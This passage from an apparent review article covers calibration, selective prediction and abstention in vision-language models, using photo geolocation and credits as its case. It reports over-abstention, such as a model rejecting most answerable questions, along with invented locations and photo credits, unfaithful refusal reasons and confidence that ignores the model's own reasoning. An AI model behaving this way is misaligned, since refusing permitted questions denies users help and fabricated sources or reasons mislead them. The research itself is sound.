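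The second test avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues hid part or all of the model's own text from it before it stated its confidence. Confidence fell slightly as they hid more of the text, up to 75%, but rose again when they hid all of it. Averaged over ten benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-4B's confidence was only 4 points higher with its text than without any of it, and VL-Calibration's was 1 point lower. Because the stated confidence was about the same when the model couldn't use its reasoning, it is not an assessment of that reasoning.

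They also looked for phrases that suggest doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck". These occurred in 22.5% of Qwen3-VL's texts and 57.2% of VL-Calibration's. Confidence did not systematically drop after such a phrase, and in Qwen3-VL it moved by no more than 2 points in 78.5% of cases. This is weaker evidence than the other tests provide, because rechecking can also correct a mistake, which would justify higher confidence.

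A last test planted a single error in an otherwise correct text by changing a colour or count in the description, a step in the reasoning, or the final answer. This lowered confidence by about 6 points on average in Qwen3-VL-4B and 5 in VL-Calibration. The small drop is partly defensible, because errors planted in the reasoning left the final answer correct, which gave some reason for confidence to stay high. When the planted error was a wrong final answer, confidence should have fallen steeply.

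In the missing-picture test by Xiao and colleagues, VL-Calibration's confidence fell from 0.834 to 0.218. Yang and colleagues left the picture in place and changed the text. Their results can be reconciled with that drop if the model bases its confidence mainly on the picture and the question, and hardly on what it has written about them. Such a confidence score could still help to rank answers, but it would not show a reader that the factory or street sign in a justification is invented.

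Both studies tested small models, mainly on maths. Yang and colleagues repeated some of their measurements on InternVL3.5-8B and found a similarly weak link, though its language component also comes from the Qwen family. Large commercial models might behave differently, but testing them this way would require access to their internal attention, which developers don't generally give outsiders.

### Confidence from probabilities and repeated answers

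If the stated number doesn't draw on the reasoning, researchers can instead infer confidence from how the model behaves. One method asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it gives to the word "true" as the confidence. When Xiao and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-VL-30B, the AUROC was 0.569, barely better than chance, and the ECE was 0.388, no better than many of the stated confidences above.

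Their own estimate of visual certainty did better at finding false descriptions. They had Qwen3-VL-4B write 1,500 detailed captions and used Gemini 3 Pro to judge whether each was correct. The estimate reached an AUROC of 0.746 and outperformed several other methods, including some that rely on repeated answers. Since the judge was itself a vision-language model, it may have missed some errors. The estimate is also harder to use in practice because it requires the probabilities of individual words. Zhang and Wang avoided such measures in GeoContext because they can't compute them for models they reach only through a company's API.

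Anyone can ask the same question several times, however. *Image-based Geo-localization for Robotics* (2025) turns agreement between location answers into a score. It takes every pair of answers, obtained from different versions of the picture or prompt, and counts the pairs that lie within a chosen distance T of each other:

consistency = 2 / (V(V − 1)) · (number of pairs within T)

V is the number of answers. If three of four answers fall in the same town and the fourth in another country, three of the six pairs agree and the consistency is 50%. The formula doesn't include the true location, so it measures how stable the answers are, not whether they are right.

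Choosing the location that repeated draws agree on can still improve accuracy. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) draws 16 locations per picture from a diffusion model that generates coordinates and no text. It groups locations within 200 km of each other and returns a central one from the largest group, which was consistently more accurate than a single draw. A split between two regions also shows which alternatives a person should check.

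For vision-language models, the gain may be smaller. *GeoLocSFT* (2025) used a version of Gemma 3 27B trained for geolocation to generate ten candidate locations per picture, then had a language model find a consensus. On one large set of street images, a single answer was within 200 km of the true location for 15.0% of pictures, and the consensus for 16.7%. At least one of the ten candidates was that close for 28.9% of pictures, so the consensus achieved only about an eighth of the possible improvement, though some of the close candidates were surely lucky guesses that no method could have picked out.

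Agreement among repeated answers is least useful when the error comes from the model's prior. If asked ten times about the Noordwijk photograph, a model may well answer Scheveningen every time, which would leave a user more confident in the wrong town than a single answer would.

Repeated answers may be more useful for comparing two pictures than for naming a place. *Scale, Don't Fine-tune* (2025) has a model rate several times how likely it is that two pictures show the same place, averages the ratings, and subtracts a penalty that is larger when they disagree more. A chatbot that had found the photograph of the kitchen in Kharkiv could use such a score to compare it with the one from Morocco before copying the credit. Consistently high ratings could still be wrong, but a person could check them by looking at the two pictures.

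## Experiments on declining to answer and on cautionary prompts

A confidence score prevents an invented location only if someone acts on it, for example by withholding every answer that scores below a threshold. Researchers call this selective prediction and judge it by coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

Two invented examples show why both coverage and risk matter. Suppose a model names a town for each of 100 photographs and gets 60 right, so its coverage is 100% and its risk is 40%. A rule is then added that makes it decline 30 of the photographs. If 25 of those 30 answers would have been wrong, the model makes 15 errors in 70 answers, and its risk falls to 21%. If the rule instead picks the 30 photographs at random, about 12 of those answers would have been wrong, which leaves 28 errors in 70 answers and a risk of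 40%. The random rule reduces the number of false claims, but someone who receives an answer has no more reason to believe it than before.

### Selective geolocation before chatbots

Panagiotopoulos, Kordopatis-Zilos and Papadopoulos (2021), in *Leveraging Selective Prediction for Reliable Image Geolocation*, applied this idea to an image classifier that generates no text. The classifier divides the world into 13,662 cells and gives each one a probability. For a sunset in Hawaii, it spreads the probability over many coastal cells around the world, but for an Egyptian monument it concentrates it in Egypt. The system answers only if enough of the probability lies within a chosen distance d of the most probable cell:

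prediction density = Σ p(c), summed over all cells c within d of the most probable one

If five neighbouring cells in Cairo each get 15%, no single cell looks convincing, but the density at 25 km is 75%. The system can therefore name the city without being sure of the district. The table shows the results on a standard set of 3,000 photographs.

| Distance that counts as correct | Risk when answering everything | Coverage with abstention | Risk with abstention |
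|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 89.9% | 15% | 62% |
| 25 km | 72.2% | 31% | 29% |
| 200 km | 63.5% | 40% | 26% |
| 750 km | 49.0% | 55% | 22% |
| 2,500 km | 33.2% | 70% | 16% |

The system placed 70.5% of the photographs it answered within 25 km of the true location, compared with 27.8% when it answered for every photograph. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues say this makes geolocation reliable enough for real-world use, but that seems too strong a claim when three in ten of the answers are wrong. The system would have placed 8.2% of the declined photographs correctly, so by declining them it also lost about a fifth of its correct answers. A stricter threshold would reduce the risk of error further but leave fewer answers.

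The table also supports giving coarser answers. The system can rarely name a street, but it can name a broad region for most photographs, so it makes sense to choose how specific to be for each picture instead of just answering or declining.

Chatbots don't output a probability for every part of the world, so this method can't be applied to them directly. Repeated answers, or a trained confidence score like the one Xiao and colleagues developed, could serve as a rough substitute.

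### Looking for more evidence before declining

A strict limit on risk can make a system decline almost every question. In *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024) set a 10% risk limit for BLIP2, an early vision-language model, on questions that combine a picture with general knowledge. The model answered fewer than 4% of the questions and withheld 94% of its correct answers.

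The ReCoVERR method gathers more evidence from the picture before declining to answer. When the vision-language model's confidence in its answer is too low, a language model writes follow-up questions, in up to ten rounds of ten questions, and the vision-language model answers them. ReCoVERR keeps a reply if the model is confident enough in it and if it makes the original answer noticeably more or less likely. It gives the original answer only if the kept replies support it with a probability of at least 0.9. In one example, a model matched the colours of a bus to the British flag with a confidence of 0.53. The replies to the follow-up questions established that the bus was yellow and blue, and the system declined.

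With a risk limit of 20%, ReCoVERR raised the coverage of another model, LLaVA-1.5, from 59.3% to 72.7%. Risk rose from 16.5% to 19.5%, still within the limit. However, wrong answers rose from 9.8% to 14.2% of all questions, so about a third of the added answers were wrong, while the method's target is no more than a fifth. With a limit of 10%, the overall risk was 11.3%, slightly too high.

ReCoVERR also needs well-calibrated confidence. When Srinivasan and colleagues accepted follow-up replies at a confidence of 0.5 instead of 0.8, BLIP2's risk rose from 16.1% to 28.4%. Models are often overconfident about places, so the same problem could arise in geolocation.

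Another difficulty is that the extra evidence comes from the same model and the same picture. Follow-up questions about the Noordwijk photograph might show conclusively that it contains a beach, a hotel and a Ferris wheel. All three also fit Scheveningen, so the system could become more willing to give the wrong answer.

### Three changes to GeoContext's prompt

Zhang and Wang tested simpler changes on current models using the GeoHint task, in which a user gives a true but imprecise hint about where a photograph was taken. When the prompt allowed "unknown", 43.6% of answers named no building, compared with 1.6% when it required a best guess.

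For roughly four in ten answers, whether the user got a building's name depended on the format. The prompts also differed in other ways; for example, the permissive one asked for a "place or shop name" and the other for the main building in the picture. Coverage clearly fell, but Zhang and Wang don't report accuracy for the permissive format, so it is unclear whether the models withheld mostly wrong names, as in the first invented example, or right and wrong ones alike, as in the second.

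The second change was to warn the model that the user's hint might be inaccurate or refer to a different nearby area, and to tell it to rely mainly on what it could see. The model was still not allowed to answer "unknown". Zhang and Wang compared 8,215 pairs of answers to prompts that differed only in the warning.

The third was a checklist that required the model, before answering, to describe the infrastructure, vegetation, architecture, script and terrain in the picture, or write "not visible". Zhang and Wang tested it with Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Qwen model at 18 sites, which gave 2,538 pairs. In the table, an answer is accurate if it is within 1 km of the site and more specific than the city. At legible sites, the models could usually give an accurate answer without a hint.

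| Change | Sites | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Hint repeated without it | Hint repeated with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Legible | 55.2% | 59.2% | 18.7% | 12.6% |
| Warning | Illegible | 22.6% | 23.0% | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| Checklist | Legible | 51.2% | 52.2% | 15.9% | 14.8% |
| Checklist | Illegible | 22.2% | 22.2% | 22.1% | 22.1% |

The warning led the models to repeat the hint less often at both kinds of site, but accuracy rose measurably only at legible sites, by 3.9 percentage points. The larger Qwen model (6.5 points) and Claude Opus 5 (6.2) gained the most there, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gained almost nothing (0.4).

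A warning changes how much weight the model gives to the evidence it has, but adds no new evidence. If a picture fits three neighbourhoods equally well and the user mentions a place in one of them, a model that ignores the hint has to choose among the three using its prior. At illegible sites, the hint was often the best evidence available, and the warning was an instruction to trust it less.

A warning might help more against a false caption, such as the one that placed the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv, but this experiment can't show by how much because the hints in GeoHint were always true.

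The warning also made the answers slightly less specific. The share that Zhang and Wang could match to a particular building fell from 27.9% to 24.7%. They interpret this as models naming a neighbourhood instead, and count it as a loss of precision. It may be an improvement for someone worried about invented places, because a correct neighbourhood is better than the wrong building.

The checklist had no measurable effect, although at least 99.7% of each model's replies included it. The models marked vegetation "not visible" in 21 to 30% of cases but never marked architecture that way. These counts show that the models filled in the checklist, but not that what they wrote was in the picture.

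The test covered only 18 sites, so it could have missed a gain of two or three points at the legible ones. The checklist also told the models to report only the script of any writing, not the words, so that they couldn't copy a place name from a sign. A version that made them read the signs might have worked better, but at illegible sites there was probably little to list in any format.

### Questions that a picture cannot answer

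GeoHint measures accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a model recognises that it should decline. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested this directly with 300 questions, half of them unanswerable, about unedited photographs. In most of the unanswerable cases in the paper's full collection, the relevant detail is too small to make out or is blocked from view. Others ask about something outside the frame or text that is too blurred to read.

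Eleven models received each question in two ways. In the first, the model received only the picture and the question. In the second, the model had to say, yes or no, whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image alone. The table gives the results for the three commercial models and two of the open ones.

| Model | Unanswerable: declined unprompted | Unanswerable: recognised when asked | Answerable: wrongly rejected when asked |
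|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 6.7% |

Unprompted, the commercial models declined 16.3% of the unanswerable questions on average, and the eight open models declined 11.4%. When asked outright whether the picture supported an answer, the commercial models identified 94.9% of these questions as unanswerable, and the open models 78.0%. It therefore helps to ask this as a separate question.

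The last column shows over-abstention, the rejection of answerable questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught almost every unanswerable question, but it also rejected most of the answerable ones. If a chatbot answered only after a "yes", Haiku would answer about 20% of the questions on this test, and about 3% of its answers would be to unanswerable questions. GPT-5.4-mini would answer about 50%, which is the ideal share because half the questions are answerable, but about 11% of its answers would be to unanswerable ones. The true risk of a wrong answer would be higher for both, because a model can also get an answerable question wrong.

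Over-abstention matters even more when most questions are answerable. At the same rates, if only 10 of 100 questions were unanswerable, Haiku would reject about 65, including 55 that had an answer.

Telling a model to abstain can also help, even without a separate question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* blamed tests that reward guessing, and instructions seem to reduce some of that guessing. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three leading vision-language models and found that a very strongly worded instruction to abstain raised the abstention score from 1% to 41%, though many unanswerable questions still received answers.

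The same study found that models abstain more readily when a question clearly makes no sense than when the evidence is poor. On one set of questions, the abstention score was 78.5% when the question no longer made sense and 26.2% when visual information was missing. When evidence is present but degraded, the models tend to try to work out the answer from it. This is worrying for geolocation, where the evidence is often a blurred shop sign or a distant road marking.

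### Is the uncertainty there but unused?

The gap between the two columns for unanswerable questions suggests that models have information about their uncertainty that they don't use. He and Chen looked for this information in two Qwen2.5-VL models. They recorded each model's internal activations just before it began to answer and found the direction that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions. For the smaller model, a score based on this direction reached an AUROC of 0.90 on new questions, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned abstention. The same model declined only 13.3% of unanswerable questions when left to answer freely.

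This is evidence that these models have some internal state for not knowing something. But it applies to visible details, such as the number of objects or the colour of a small one. Of the 926 unanswerable questions in the full collection, only 16 required information from outside the picture. A photographer's name almost always has to come from outside the picture, so a model could have a good internal signal that text is too blurred to read but a poor one that it doesn't know who took the photo.

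Users of commercial chatbots can't read these activations, but they can ask the same question repeatedly and compare the answers. He and Chen had the smaller Qwen model answer each question ten times and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. This method correctly distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions 69% of the time, compared with 82% for a classifier trained on the activations.

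They also trained the two models to state whether they would answer or decline before writing anything else. The smaller model's share of correct decisions rose from 56.7% to 86.3%, but on two other benchmarks it rose only from 53.3% to 56.8% and from 50.6% to 55.4%. Always answering would be correct about half the time. Most of what the model learned therefore didn't carry over to other kinds of unanswerable question, so a model trained this way would need a separate test on places and credits.

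Good results on older benchmarks may also overstate how well models recognise missing evidence. A classifier that He and Chen trained on only the question text of MM-UPD, a widely used benchmark, identified the unanswerable questions with 90% accuracy. A model could also learn to identify these questions from their wording.

MM-UPD guards against over-abstention by pairing each solvable question with an unsolvable version. A model gets credit for "dual accuracy" only if it answers the first correctly and declines the second (*Dr. No*, 2026). A model that declines everything scores zero, as does one that answers everything. A geolocation test could use two copies of a street photograph in the same way, one with a readable sign that identifies the town and one with the sign blurred.

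### Does more reasoning lead to more abstention?

*AbstentionBench* (2025), which tested language models on text, found that training models to reason often makes them worse at abstaining (declining to answer). The researchers also varied how long one reasoning model could think, from 512 to 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). More thinking improved its accuracy, but abstention didn't improve on one set of maths questions and got worse on another. Models sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer.

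Vision-language models show a similar pattern. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) covered the important parts of pictures with mosaics. The models reflected more on what they had seen and on their reasoning, but had only a limited ability to decline to answer. Phrases such as "let me look again" are therefore poor evidence that a model will decline when it can't see enough. These findings fit the Tow Center's observation that chatbots declined less often in their longer research modes.

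Training can change this, however. In one comparison, He and Chen trained a small model to give short answers, either with or without writing out its reasoning first. With the reasoning, it declined 73.3% of unanswerable questions instead of 28.0%, but it also answered fewer of the answerable ones (81.3% instead of 98.0%). Unlike ordinary reasoning training, this training included examples in which the right conclusion was to decline. That may explain why the studies' results differ, although the studies also used different models and questions.

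### Refusals on privacy grounds

A model may also decline because developers trained it not to help people find someone's home. This kind of refusal doesn't show how uncertain the model is, since it might be able to locate the house exactly. The rule in the second invented example at the start of this section could have been to decline every photograph of a private home. If the model locates homes as accurately as other scenes, that rule lowers coverage and leaves risk at 40%, though it may still be a good rule because it makes people's homes harder to find.

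Tests that count every refusal as abstention mix two behaviours. A model that seems cautious might decline when the evidence is weak, or it might refuse anything that looks like a residential street and invent locations for everything else.

A model may also invent its reason for declining to answer, so the stated reason doesn't reliably show why it declined. He and Chen tested an earlier method that detects unanswerable questions and makes the model begin its reply with "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because". With the smaller Qwen model, the method correctly decided whether to answer in 81.3% of cases, but only 26.0% of the replies had either a correct answer or a valid explanation of what was missing. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) therefore examines the stated reason for a refusal as well as the decision to refuse.

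A better test would change the evidence while keeping the privacy concern the same. Someone could submit two copies of a photograph of a house, one with a readable street sign and one with the sign blurred. A model that declines only the blurred copy is probably responding to the evidence, while one that declines both may be following a privacy rule. Asking only for the country would also reduce the privacy concern, since that rarely exposes anyone's home.

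### Supplying evidence instead of caution

A model that declines to answer can avoid giving a wrong credit, but it still doesn't supply the right one. In the Tow Center's test, a perfect rule for declining would have withheld the 266 answers that were not fully correct, leaving only the 5% that were. A fact-checker could trace all ten photographs through a reverse image search, so for published pictures like these, image matching could in principle help far more than making models cautious.

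Search results don't always help. GPT-4o gave worse answers when it had Google Lens results. GeoSearch, which checks whether the pictures really match, did improve accuracy, but it was compared with another geolocation method, not with a cautious prompt. That comparison scored only locations, not credits, as did the tests by Qian and colleagues, who gave models web search tools.

None of these experiments tried both image matching and cautionary prompts on the same photographs, so they don't establish whether image matching reduces invented sources more than cautionary prompts do. To compare the two fairly, researchers would give one model the same photographs under four conditions: an ordinary prompt, a cautionary prompt, pages found by image matching, and both the pages and the cautionary prompt. They would count correct, wrong and withheld answers separately for the place, date, photographer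 and first publication.

The choice of pictures would strongly affect the result. With agency photographs, image matching would probably win easily, because the page where the picture appears often includes the credit. With a bystander's new photograph, there may be no page to find, and the model would have to decline to name a source. A third group should be pictures that circulate mainly with false captions. Image matching would find copies of these too, but the system might then repeat the false captions, as happened in Full Fact's test of Google Lens.

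A chatbot could combine the two remedies by naming a photographer only if a page with the same picture credits one, and otherwise saying that it found no credit. When it finds none, it should claim no more than that, whereas GPT-5 said that the Gaza photograph was AI-generated.
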